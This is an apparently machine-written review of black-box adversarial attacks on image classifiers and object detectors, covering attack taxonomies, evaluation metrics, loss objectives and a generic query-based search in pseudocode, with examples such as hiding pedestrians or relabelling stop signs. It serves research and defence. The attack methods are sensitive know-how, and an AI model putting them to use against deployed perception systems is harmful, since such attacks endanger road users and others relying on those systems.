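# Black-box adversarial attacks classified by consequence: vanishing, targeted, untargeted and population-level failures

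## Classifiers, detectors and attacks made from outside the model

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a trained machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong output. Most research concerns images, where the change is usually a shift in pixel values so slight that a person still recognises the picture. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's parameters or its gradients (measures of how changing each pixel affects the output), and can at most send inputs and read outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls these attacks the most practical because they use the same interfaces as ordinary users.

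Such attacks can be sorted by their consequence. In a vanishing failure, an object that the model had detected disappears from its output. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that detects a dog on the road and then loses the dog's bounding box, so the passenger has to brake. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only with a wrong output that the attacker chose in advance. In a population-level failure, a single fixed alteration makes the model fail on a large share of the images it processes.

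### What the models return

An image classifier takes a whole picture and returns one score for each class in its list. For a photograph of a road sign, the scores might be 0.92 for "stop", 0.05 for "speed limit" and 0.03 for "give way". The class with the highest score becomes the label, so an attack on a classifier has only that label to change.

An object detector locates objects as well as classifying them. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the output as a list with one entry per object. Each entry contains a class and four numbers for the position and size of a box. Many detectors add a confidence for each class, and some add an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object.

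Most detectors produce this short list from a very large number of candidate boxes spread over the picture. In designs such as Faster R-CNN and YOLOv4, the candidates start as anchors, preset boxes that the network shifts and resizes. Faster R-CNN works in two stages, first proposing regions and then classifying them, while the YOLO family, which is popular in industry for its speed, predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current member of that family. Its dense output has 8,400 candidates, each with four numbers for the box and one score per class, but no separate objectness score. With the 80 object classes of COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs, that comes to about 700,000 numbers per picture.

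Next the detector drops every candidate whose confidence is below a threshold, say 0.25. The rest still include duplicates, because neighbouring candidates mark the same object. The detector finds these by measuring intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose one box on a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a second of the same size sits 10 pixels to the right. They share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so their IoU is 0.6. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, often 0.5, and repeats this with the next-best remaining box. With that limit, NMS would delete whichever of the two pedestrian boxes has the lower confidence.

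These steps make a detector harder to attack than a classifier in one respect. To hide a pedestrian, the attacker has to push every candidate box on that pedestrian below the threshold. If only the best box falls below it, NMS keeps the next-best one and the pedestrian is still detected. NIST makes the same point about road signs, noting that an attack on a detector must succeed in many boxes of different scales at once.

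Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, removed duplicates differently. Their detector, DETR, uses a transformer, a type of network whose elements all exchange information with one another. It has 100 prediction slots, and each returns either a box with a class or "no object". A COCO image contains about seven objects on average, so most slots return "no object". During training, an algorithm matches each real object to exactly one slot and trains all the others to return "no object", which penalises a second box on the same pedestrian. Carion and colleagues also tested whether NMS still helped. It did after the first layer of the decoder (the part of the network that fills the slots), because the slots had not yet exchanged information and several could predict the same object. After the last layers, NMS slightly lowered accuracy by deleting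 correct boxes.

Both designs are current. Jocher and colleagues report that most detectors built on convolutional networks, which are the older type, still rely on NMS, and YOLO26 can produce either the 8,400 candidates for NMS to filter or at most 300 detections without it. Its versions score between 40.9 and 57.5 on COCO, on a measure explained below. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) presented a transformer detector, the first real-time model to pass 60. The attack literature lags behind these models. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) reports that YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN are by far the most commonly tested detectors, and both date from before 2020.

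### Perturbations and their budgets

If x is the original image and δ is the change made to it, the model receives x + δ. The change is called the perturbation. For example, changing a grey image of four pixels from (120, 130, 140, 150) to (123, 130, 136, 150), on the usual scale from 0 to 255, gives the perturbation (3, 0, −4, 0). The perturbation's budget, usually written ε, is a limit on its size, which can be measured in several ways.

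- The L0 norm counts the changed pixels: 2.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length: √(9 + 16) = 5.
- The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any one pixel: 4.

Adding 2 to every pixel of the original instead raises L0 to 4 and lowers L2 to 4 and L∞ to 2. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 3 may use this second perturbation but not the first, while an attacker who may change only two pixels is limited to the first. Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so an L∞ budget of 8 appears as 8/255, or about 0.03.

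Perturbation budgets (ε) from different papers may not be comparable. Winter and colleagues compared three attacks on detectors and found that each used ε differently. EBAD limits the final perturbation to ε, CAA limits only each step of the search, and OSFD with ε = 5 produced images that differed from the originals by as much as 7.

None of the norms measures what a person sees. Blurring a photograph, for example, can change its look a great deal while producing only a small L2 distance from the original. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to motivate an alternative called LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which runs both images through a trained neural network and compares the network's internal activations. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements, most of them about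 which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original, and used them to adjust the weight of the activations. The resulting measure agreed with people much better than the older measures did.

LPIPS is 0 for identical images. Winter and colleagues found perturbations hardly visible when an attack's average LPIPS was below 0.2 and saw artefacts above 0.3, though they call this a purely empirical observation, and the values vary considerably from image to image. Ranking attacks by LPIPS gives a different order from ranking them by L∞ norm. OSFD had the smallest L∞ norm in their benchmark, 7, but it was not the least visible attack. Its LPIPS was 0.19, while EBAD, with a larger L∞ budget of 10, scored only 0.11.

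### What an attacker outside the model can see

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on classifiers, distinguishes attackers by the feedback they get. Attackers with the most feedback receive the scores of all classes. Others receive the scores of only the few highest classes, or only the final label (the "hard-label" setting). Those with the least cannot query the model at all before the attack. NIST divides attacks that query the model more coarsely, into score-based attacks, which use confidences, and decision-based attacks, which use only labels.

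Commercial services often return only the top few scores, but Suya and colleagues found only one earlier attack designed for that case. They built a stronger one and tested it with access to the top score and up to 100,000 queries per image. A hard-label attack, which uses only the predicted label, mostly did better, so extra feedback doesn't guarantee a stronger attack unless the method uses it well.

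An attacker querying a detector sees only the final list of detections, not the candidates that the threshold and NMS removed. Navaratnarajah and colleagues test two levels of access, one that gives only the position and label of each box and one that also gives the confidence. Authors disagree about where black-box access ends. EBAD stands for "ensemble-based black-box attacks on dense prediction", but Winter and colleagues class it as grey-box (requiring partial inside knowledge) because the attack uses the victim model's loss, the error measure minimised in training.

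A query attack sends an altered image to the victim model, keeps the alteration if the output moves in the desired direction, and repeats this until it succeeds or runs out of queries. Hard-label query attacks usually start with an image that already gets the wrong label and move it step by step toward the original, because a small change to the original tends to leave its label unchanged. A transfer attack builds the perturbation on a surrogate model, which the attacker controls and can compute gradients for, and then uses the image on the victim in the hope that both models make the same mistake. Some attacks combine the two approaches by using a surrogate to find a good starting point for the queries.

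### One street scene and four failures

An example image shows a street with a pedestrian, a car and a stop sign. Without an attack, the detector returns three boxes, all correct. A box is correct if it has the right class and its intersection over union (IoU) with the real object exceeds a set limit. Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, so both are 3/3.

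Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall for one class. To compute it, researchers rank all boxes of the class by confidence and average the precision over the levels of recall. Suppose a detector finds the only real pedestrian with a confidence of 0.90 but also reports a poster as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.95. The poster ranks first, so only one of the two boxes is correct when the list reaches the real pedestrian, and AP for pedestrians is 0.5. If the poster had a confidence of 0.40, the real pedestrian would rank first and AP would be 1. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. Attack papers generally set the IoU limit at 0.5, whereas the COCO scores given above average over limits from 0.5 to 0.95 and appear as percentages.

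The table shows three attacks on the scene, with mAP taken over the three classes present.

| Attack | Boxes returned | Precision | Recall | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | pedestrian, car, stop sign | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| Vanishing | car, stop sign | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Targeted | pedestrian, car, speed-limit sign | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Untargeted | truck, stop sign | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.33 |

The targeted attack counted as a success only if the model labeled the stop sign as a speed-limit sign. For the untargeted attack, any error was enough, and the model labeled a car as a truck and missed a pedestrian.

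The vanishing and targeted attacks result in the same mAP, although missing a pedestrian and misreading a sign are different dangers. Winter and colleagues therefore add a measure that merges all classes into one before computing AP, so that only location matters. This AP is 0.67 under the vanishing attack and 1.00 under the targeted attack.

A vanishing failure can also leave mAP unchanged. Researchers compute mAP with nearly all boxes kept; Robinson and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.01. If an attack lowers the pedestrian's confidence from 0.90 to 0.10, a car that acts only on boxes above 0.25 no longer reacts to the pedestrian, but the box still enters the calculation and mAP for this scene remains at 1.00. Over a large set of images, mAP would fall somewhat because the weakened box would rank below false ones. Carion and colleagues raised DETR's score by 2 points by replacing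 "no object" with the second-best class in every empty slot, which shows that including low-confidence boxes can increase mAP.

Attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is a more direct measure. If the pedestrian vanishes in 60 of 100 attacked images, the rate is 60%. But each study defines success in its own way. Winter and colleagues point out that EBAD requires the chosen wrong label on a box with an IoU above 0.3, while ASC, a vanishing attack, counts an object as found only if a box reaches an IoU of 0.5 and a confidence threshold that depends on the detector. A box with an IoU of 0.4 would meet EBAD's overlap requirement but not ASC's. Comparing a rate of 80% in one paper with 60% in another may therefore be of little use in judging which attack is stronger.

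The fourth kind, population-level failure, involves more than one scene. The attacker computes a perturbation from other images and adds the same pixel changes to this street scene and 999 more pictures, without fitting them to any of the 1,000. The failure is population-level if the model fails on, say, 800 of them. It can coincide with the other kinds, for instance when the perturbation makes pedestrians vanish throughout the set.

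"Population-level" is a descriptive term. The usual technical term is "universal", which appears in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and is also used by NIST. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives "image-agnostic" as a synonym. For classifiers, both papers measure success by the fooling rate or fooling ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added. Suya and colleagues instead define untargeted success against the true label. The two measures can differ on images that the model already misclassified. For example, a perturbation that corrects such an image raises the fooling rate.

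## How surveys and standards sort attacks by consequence

Researchers sorted attacks by consequence before deep networks became the usual targets. The first schemes covered security systems with two possible outputs. Later researchers added categories when models began to choose among many classes, and added more when models began to output lists of objects.

### From two labels to many

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, took a network intrusion detection system as their example. It examines each event on a computer network and labels it "normal" or "intrusion". They described attacks on such a system along three axes:

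- Influence. A causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the finished model.
- Specificity. A targeted attack concerns one particular input or a small set of them, while an indiscriminate attack may use any input that works. Barreno and colleagues treated this as a continuous spectrum.
- Security violation. An integrity attack gets an intrusion past the system as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors, both missed intrusions and false alarms, that the system becomes unusable.

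The adversarial attacks discussed here are exploratory. An attack is targeted if the attacker needs one particular exploit to get through, and indiscriminate if any exploit will do. As an example of an availability attack, Barreno and colleagues describe an attacker who makes the system reject so many legitimate web connections that the administrator has to disable it.

With only two labels, every input has exactly one wrong label, so "targeted" did not refer to choosing a wrong label.

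*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot et al., 2016) lists four goals for an attack on a deep network. Suppose a classifier gives a stop sign a score of 0.92 for "stop". The mildest goal, confidence reduction, is to lower that score, for instance to 0.55, without changing the label. Misclassification changes the label to anything other than "stop". In targeted misclassification, the attacker produces some input, possibly meaningless noise, that receives a chosen label such as "speed limit". Source/target misclassification requires a chosen label on a chosen input, so the classifier must label this particular stop sign "speed limit". Most papers now call the second goal untargeted and the fourth targeted, a distinction that arises only with three or more classes.

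"Targeted" had acquired two meanings, which Biggio and Roli tried to separate in *Wild Patterns*, their 2018 review of more than a decade of research in the field. They used "targeted" and "indiscriminate" only for the choice of inputs, and treated the choice of wrong label as a separate property called error specificity. An attack is error-specific if the input has to end up in a particular class and error-generic if any wrong class will do. Causing the stop sign at one junction to be misread as anything else is therefore a targeted, error-generic attack, while causing any sign anywhere to be misread as a speed-limit sign is an indiscriminate, error-specific one. In a footnote, Biggio and Roli explain that they rejected another paper's use of "targeted" for specific errors because it could be confused with the older sense, which concerns inputs.

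The current NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an attack as targeted if the attacker chooses the resulting class and untargeted if the result is any other incorrect class. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance meant to give researchers and security staff a common language. For predictive models, it divides attackers' objectives into availability breakdowns, integrity violations and privacy compromises. Its index also has a heading for supply-chain attacks.

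Evasion, NIST's term for adversarial attacks on a finished model, comes under integrity, and black-box evasion has its own entry there. Energy-latency attacks, which need only black-box access, come under availability. The discussion of evasion includes universal perturbations, but the index has no entry for vanishing or fabrication. An attack that hides a pedestrian and one that changes the label of a photograph are both simply evasion. (Anyone citing the index should know that NIST's web page for Vassilev and colleagues has carried a note since June 2025 about an error on the page where the index begins. A future revision is to correct it.)

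The term "integrity" has also broadened since 2006. Barreno and colleagues used it only for missed intrusions, whereas the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues includes any forced prediction that serves the attacker's objective. The two therefore classify population-level failures differently. A single perturbation that makes a model fail on 800 of 1,000 images may well make the model unusable, which is how Barreno and colleagues defined an availability attack. NIST classifies the same failure as evasion, which it counts as an integrity attack.

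### Schemes made for detectors

A classifier always returns a label, but a detector can also miss an object or report one that is not there, so schemes for detectors had to add categories for both errors. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao et al., 2019) divides attacks on detectors into hiding attacks, which cause the first error, and appearing attacks, which cause the second. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia et al., 2022), which tests attacks on a real vehicle's traffic-sign recognition, keeps hiding and appearance attacks and adds non-target attacks, which give a sign any wrong class, and target attacks, which give it a chosen one.

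The scheme that later surveys most resemble appeared between those two papers. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) presented a family of attacks called TOG (targeted objectness gradient). The untargeted version succeeds with any incorrect result, while three other versions each have a specified effect: object-vanishing, object-fabrication and targeted object-mislabelling. The mislabelling version is meant to change only the classes and leave the boxes where they were. In one example, the detector labels stop signs as umbrellas but still finds the person and the car in the pictures.

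Nguyen and colleagues place a similar list inside the older security framework. They class random output, vanishing, fabrication and miscategorisation as attacks on integrity, and slowed inference as an attack on availability. Winter and colleagues sort the attacks in their survey mainly by outcome, without the security headings. Their six categories are mislabelling, fabrication, vanishing, random output, inference latency and other.

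The same division appears in research on backdoors. A backdoor attacker tampers with a model's training so that the model later makes errors whenever a certain trigger, such as a particular mug, is in view. Unlike the black-box attacks discussed here, these attacks require influence over training, but their consequences for a detector are the same. *ODPure* (2026), on removing backdoors from detectors, sorts these consequences into misclassification, disappearance and generation. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three classes and divides each into targeted and untargeted forms.

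The table shows how the names correspond.

| Scheme | Object removed | Object added | Object given a wrong class | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | hiding | appearing | – | – |
| Jia and colleagues | hiding | appearance | target, non-target | – |
| Chow and colleagues | vanishing | fabrication | targeted mislabelling | untargeted |
| Nguyen and colleagues | vanishing | fabrication | miscategorisation | random output |
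| Winter and colleagues | vanishing | fabrication | mislabelling | random output |
| Liu and colleagues | disappearance | generation | misclassification | – |

Most of these schemes cover white-box and black-box attacks together. In *Understanding Black-Box Attacks Against Object Detectors from a User's Perspective*, Midtlid, Åsheim and Li (2022) reviewed only black-box attacks and asked what someone who relies on a detector needs to know. Their systematic literature review found 29 methods. For each one, they recorded the knowledge the attacker needs, the consequences, how far the attack generalises and which mitigations might work. Highly generalisable attacks were becoming more common and already made up more than half of the total.

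More than half of the recent attacks had never been tested against any mitigation, so a user could learn what kind of failure to expect from them but not whether a defence would prevent it. Midtlid and colleagues were also right to record consequence and generalisability separately, because an attack can generalise to new images, new models or both whether it hides objects or relabels them.

### Outcome, intent and scope

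The terms vanishing, targeted, untargeted and population-level describe three different properties of an attack: its outcome, its intent and its scope. "Vanishing" describes what happened to the detector's output. "Targeted" and "untargeted" describe which results the attacker would have counted as success. "Population-level" describes how many inputs one perturbation works on. A single attack can therefore be vanishing, targeted and population-level at once.

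The first paper on the TOG attacks, *TOG* (2020), gives an example of two attacks that differ in scope but have the same outcome. The test image shows a person riding a bicycle, and without an attack the detector SSD300 finds both. It finds neither after a vanishing attack with a perturbation computed for that image, and the same happens after a universal perturbation prepared beforehand is added. Both perturbations came from a white-box method, but the attacker's access to the model does not affect how the result is classified.

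The examples below apply the three axes to the street scene with a pedestrian, a car and a stop sign. "Many images" means that one fixed perturbation is added to 1,000 such scenes and produces the stated result in 800 of them.

| Outcome | Scope | Untargeted: any error would have counted | Targeted: only this error counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | One image | The pedestrian happens to disappear | The pedestrian disappears, as planned |
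| Vanishing | Many images | Various objects disappear | Pedestrians disappear, as planned |
| Mislabelling | One image | The car happens to become a truck | The stop sign becomes a speed-limit sign, as planned |
| Mislabelling | Many images | Various objects get wrong classes | Stop signs become speed-limit signs, as planned |
| Fabrication | One image | A bicycle happens to appear on the empty pavement | A second stop sign appears, as planned |
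| Fabrication | Many images | Various false objects appear | A false stop sign appears, as planned |

In the classification by Winter and colleagues, EBAD is a mislabelling attack fitted to each image, and the attacker chooses the new class. U-DOS and PhantomSponges both use universal perturbations, U-DOS to make objects vanish and PhantomSponges to add objects that do not exist. OSFD is untargeted and fitted to each image, so it may cause any mixture of missing, false and mislabelled objects.

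OSFD also exposes a weakness in the published schemes. Winter and colleagues list "random output" as an outcome, but they define it by the lack of any specific intention and count all such attacks as untargeted. The category therefore repeats the information about intent and doesn't show whether OSFD tends to hide pedestrians or relabel them. Nguyen and colleagues' list has the same problem.

Scope is also easy to confuse with the older term "indiscriminate". An indiscriminate attack, as Barreno and colleagues define it, may use any input that works, but the attacker can still compute a new perturbation for each input. An attacker who runs 1,000 separate searches on 1,000 photographs and succeeds on 800 has a high success rate but has not caused a population-level failure.

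### Whether vanishing counts as targeted

Authors agree that replacing "stop" with a chosen class is targeted. They disagree about attacks meant to make an object disappear.

Chow and colleagues class vanishing as targeted because the attacker specifies the effect in advance. An untargeted attack may also make objects vanish, but false or mislabelled objects would have counted equally as success. Nguyen and colleagues also class vanishing as targeted, because they treat "background", or the absence of a detection, as the class the attacker chose. *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (2023), which introduced the vanishing attack ASC, accepts that vanishing "can be taken as a targeted attack". The mislabelling attack in its experiment is untargeted, and lowers the confidence in the correct class without specifying a replacement.

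Winter and colleagues use "targeted" in nearly the opposite way. They associate targeted attacks mainly with mislabelling and define them as attacks in which the attacker can choose which class the detector will predict. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) defines the goal even more strictly, as getting the detector to report a specific wrong label. That definition excludes vanishing, since a missing object has no label. Fabrication can qualify if the attacker chooses the class of the false object, as in the attack the paper proposes.

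Liu and colleagues divide vanishing attacks into targeted ones, which make all objects of one chosen category disappear and leave the other predictions intact, and untargeted ones, which make every detection in the image disappear. Chow and colleagues' vanishing attack also aims to leave the detector with no objects, but they call it targeted. The names differ because Liu and colleagues classify attacks by which objects the attacker chose, and Chow and colleagues by which kind of error the attacker chose.

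The choice of definition affects factual claims about the field. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* reports that there is less research on targeted attacks than on untargeted ones, and that all existing targeted methods work by mislabelling objects the detector has already found. The second claim is true only if vanishing attacks don't count as targeted, because TOG's vanishing attack was already two years old. Definitions also affect measurement. Chow and colleagues report mAP for every attack but define a success rate only for the three they call targeted. For vanishing, that rate is the share of originally detected objects that no detection covers after the attack. If a benchmark classed vanishing as untargeted and followed the same rule, it would report only the fall in mAP, which can fail to show that a pedestrian has vanished.

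The "background class" argument works better for some detectors than for others. DETR can output "no object", so an attack that hides a pedestrian replaces one possible output with another that the attacker chose. YOLO26 has no such output and instead gives low scores for every class, so "background" is only a convenient name for that result.

If an attack is targeted whenever only a result chosen in advance counts as success, then a deliberate vanishing attack is targeted whatever the detector's architecture. This seems the better definition, because it separates an attacker who needs a pedestrian to go undetected from one who would be satisfied with a mislabelled car. However, "targeted" is still commonly used only for attacks with a chosen class, so readers should check whether a claim that "targeted attacks are harder" also covers vanishing attacks.

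### Fabrication, shifted boxes and slowed inference

Fabrication is the most obvious gap in the four-way list, since every detector scheme in the table above includes it. It is the opposite of vanishing because the detector reports an object that isn't there, so a car might brake for a nonexistent pedestrian. Fabrication can also occur in an image that contains no objects, where there are no existing detections to relabel or remove. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* gives this as a reason why methods built for mislabelling do not carry over to fabrication.

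An attack can also move the boxes while leaving every object detected and correctly labelled. Winter and colleagues put ShiftAttack, which does only this, in their remainder category. Standard scoring doesn't count a shift as a separate kind of failure. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and an attack moves it 20 pixels to the side. The old and new boxes share 2,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so their IoU is 0.33. At the usual threshold of 0.5, this counts as one missed pedestrian and one false one, the same as if the attack had combined vanishing with fabrication. A planner that only has to brake for someone in the road might still respond correctly, but one that has to steer around the person might not. Errors of position can easily end up in another category. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, mention shrinking boxes under vanishing.

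Slowed inference differs from all of these because it can do harm even when the detections are correct. A real-time system cannot use detections that arrive too late. The usual method is to flood the detector with false objects. NMS compares the surviving boxes of a class with one another, and if none overlap enough to be deleted, n boxes require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 12.5 million for 5,000. A detector without NMS has no such step to overload. PhantomSponges exploits NMS but is designed to preserve the detections of real objects, so it causes both fabrication and delay. Nguyen and colleagues would count the fabrication as a violation of integrity and the delay as a violation of availability.

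*Steal Now and Attack Later* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies latency attacks under black-box conditions. These attacks aim to create many false objects, but the detector's output omits candidate boxes below the confidence threshold, so the attacker can't see which ones are close to passing it. Unlike an attacker hiding a pedestrian, who can watch the confidence of a visible box fall if the detector reports it, an attacker trying to create a new object may see no change until the box appears.

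## The objective behind each kind of failure

To improve a perturbation step by step, an attacker needs a number that shows whether the latest change helped. This number, the attack's objective, largely determines which failure the attack causes. The attacker can use the same search method for different failures.

### Any wrong label or a chosen one

Training changes a classifier's parameters to lower its loss. For one picture, the loss is usually −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. An attacker changes the picture instead of the parameters. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct label, and a targeted attack lowers the loss on a label the attacker chose.

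Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat the scores cat 2.0, dog 1.6 and truck −1.0. The standard softmax function converts these scores into probabilities of 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03, so the loss is 0.54 for "cat" and 3.54 for "truck".

Attackers can also work with the scores directly. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) subtracts the highest other score from the true label's score. Here that margin is 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4, and the label changes once it falls below zero. For an attack targeting "truck", the margin is the highest other score minus the truck score, which is 3.0 here.

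In a linear classifier, each score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so these margins can be converted into distances. A perturbation δ changes the gap between dog and cat by (w_dog − w_cat) · δ, where w_dog and w_cat are the two classes' weights. This change is at most the L2 norm of the weight difference times the L2 norm of δ. If every such difference has norm 2, closing the gap of 0.4 takes a perturbation of length 0.4/2 = 0.2, and closing the gap of 3.0 between truck and cat takes at least 3.0/2 = 1.5.

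A length of 1.5 is slightly too short, because truck must score higher than dog as well as cat. If the attacker moves 1.5 in the direction that most raises truck's score relative to cat's, those two scores tie, but dog scores 1.1 higher than both, so the label is "dog". The shortest perturbation that reaches "truck" has a length of about 1.63. At that point all three scores are equal, and a tiny further step gives truck the highest score.

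The exact formula for the objective therefore matters. Winter and colleagues give a common form for targeted attacks, in which the attacker raises the loss on the true label minus the loss on the target. With the loss used here, that difference equals the truck score minus the cat score and leaves out the dog score. An attacker who stopped as soon as the difference reached zero would have caused an untargeted error but not the targeted one.

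### The loss terms of a detector

A detector's training loss usually has three parts, one each for whether a box contains an object (objectness), where the box is, and which class it has. Chow and colleagues built their TOG attacks from these parts. All of the attacks repeat one update:

x′ ← Π[ x′ − α · sign(∇L(x′, O*)) ]

x′ is the current altered image and O* is a list of detections. L measures how far the detector's output is from O*, and the gradient ∇L gives each pixel's effect on L. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel, α is the step size, and Π brings the image back within the budget. The minus sign lowers L, and a plus sign would raise it. In *TOG*'s experiments, single-image attacks took 10 steps of 0.008 within an L∞ budget of 0.031, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

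| Attack | Loss used | List of detections O* | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | all three parts | the real objects | raise |
| Vanishing | objectness | an empty list | lower |
| Fabrication | objectness | an empty list | raise |
| Mislabelling | all three parts | the same boxes with new classes | lower |

Vanishing and fabrication attacks use the same loss and differ only in whether they lower or raise it. When the list of target objects is empty, the objectness loss is the sum of −log(1 − C) over all candidate boxes, where C is a box's objectness score. Vanishing lowers this sum, which pushes the scores towards 0, and fabrication raises it, which pushes them towards 1.

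An attack's name does not always match its formula. The first version of fabrication, in *TOG*, raised the full loss measured against the detector's original detections. This objective rewards every kind of error and is almost exactly what Chow and colleagues later called the untargeted attack.

The right loss term also depends on the detector. Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, adapted TOG to five detectors. For vanishing, they used the objectness loss on YOLOv3. SSD and RetinaNet have no separate objectness loss but include "background" among their classes, so Li and Shafto used the class loss for both vanishing and mislabelling, changing only the desired class. Faster R-CNN needed two terms for vanishing, the objectness loss of the stage that proposes regions and the class loss of the stage that classifies them. By the same reasoning, an attacker who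 wants objects to vanish would lower every class score on YOLO26, which has no objectness score, and raise the "no object" score on DETR.

Fabricating objects can also require more than reversing the direction of the objective. *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (2021), on detectors that combine several sensors, reversed the sign of the vanishing loss but had to add a term that made the first stage propose a box in the desired place. *Daedalus* (2019) fabricates objects by defeating NMS. Its objective raises the confidence of the boxes and reduces their overlap, for example by shrinking them and moving their centres apart, so that NMS no longer treats them as duplicates.

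### All candidates or any candidate

Suppose a detector has three overlapping candidate boxes on a pedestrian, with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and a threshold of 0.25. Without an attack, NMS keeps the first box and deletes the other two. To make the pedestrian vanish, an attacker has to lower the confidences by just over 0.65, 0.35 and 0.05, all with the same perturbation. If the resulting confidences were 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, the attack would fail because the third box would still be above the threshold.

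Fabrication needs only one candidate. If a box on an empty stretch of road has a confidence of 0.05, raising it by 0.20 creates a false object, and if that box proves hard to raise, any other background box will do. With s_i as the confidence of candidate i, the two objectives are:

- Vanishing: lower the maximum of s_i over all candidates on the object until it is below the threshold.
- Fabrication: raise the maximum of s_i over all background candidates until it reaches the threshold.

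In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) used the first objective to hide stop signs from YOLOv2. The loss was the highest "stop sign" probability across all the boxes, five in each of 361 grid cells. For their creation attack, they first raised the confidence that a box contained some object to 0.2, then raised the probability that this object was a stop sign. Because the detector kept any box where the product of these two numbers was at least 0.1, a class probability above 50% was then enough.

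TOG's vanishing attack lowers the sum of −log(1 − C) over the candidate boxes, where C is a box's objectness score. This sum can rank perturbations wrongly. Suppose the detector's confidences are these objectness scores, and one perturbation leaves the pedestrian's three boxes at 0.24 each while another leaves them at 0.05, 0.05 and 0.5. Only the first hides the pedestrian, but its sum is 0.82 and the second's is 0.80, so an attacker who minimised the sum would prefer the second.

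The maximum ranks these two correctly, but the box with the highest score can keep changing during the search, according to *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021). That attack optimises the position of an adversarial patch as well as its pattern, and the changes made its search for a position unstable. Attacking all boxes equally didn't solve the problem, because most of them were inaccurate and drew the patch to poor positions. *Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection* (2020) used the maximum alone against YOLOv4. This was hard against Faster R-CNN because it proposes an enormous number of regions, so the attack added a second term to erase as many boxes as possible.

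### One search for every objective

TOG needs the victim model's gradients. Two common kinds of query attack do without them, and both need only the value of the objective.

The first kind estimates the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, add a small random pattern u to the image, subtract the same pattern from the image, and query the model with both versions. Suppose the cat's margin over the other classes is 0.38 with the pattern added and 0.42 with it subtracted. Adding more of the pattern should then lower the margin. If F is the objective and σ the size of the patterns, the estimate from n random patterns is:

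∇F(x) ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [F(x + σu) − F(x − σu)] · u

The attacker then takes a step as in TOG, using the estimate in place of the true gradient.

The second kind, random search, keeps a random change if the objective improves. In the L∞ version of Square Attack, Andriushchenko and colleagues start with vertical stripes that use the full budget and then repeatedly change one randomly placed square, which becomes smaller as the search goes on. A simplified version looks like this:

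```
search(images, objective, budget, rounds):
    d = random perturbation within budget
    best = average of objective(model(x + d)) over images
    repeat rounds times:
        trial = d with one random square changed, within budget
        value = average of objective(model(x + trial)) over images
        if value < best:
            d = trial
            best = value
    return d

untargeted  = true label's score - highest other score
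targeted    = highest other score - target label's score
vanishing   = highest confidence on the chosen object
fabrication = -(highest confidence on the background)
```

The search works the same way whatever the objective means. To switch from hiding a pedestrian to creating one, the attacker passes "fabrication" instead of "vanishing" and leaves the rest unchanged. The search produces a perturbation for a single image if the list of images contains only one, and a universal perturbation if it contains many.

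Researchers have reused published attacks in this way. In *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (2022), Liang, Wu and colleagues gave a detector objective to four query attacks designed for classifiers, including Square Attack and the gradient-estimation method of Ilyas and colleagues. The objective is a box's overlap with the real object of the same class while the box's confidence is above a set level, and the confidence itself below that level. Square Attack worked best of the four. Navaratnarajah and colleagues ran Square Attack and two other query methods with three goals each: removing a detection, changing its class and adding a new one.

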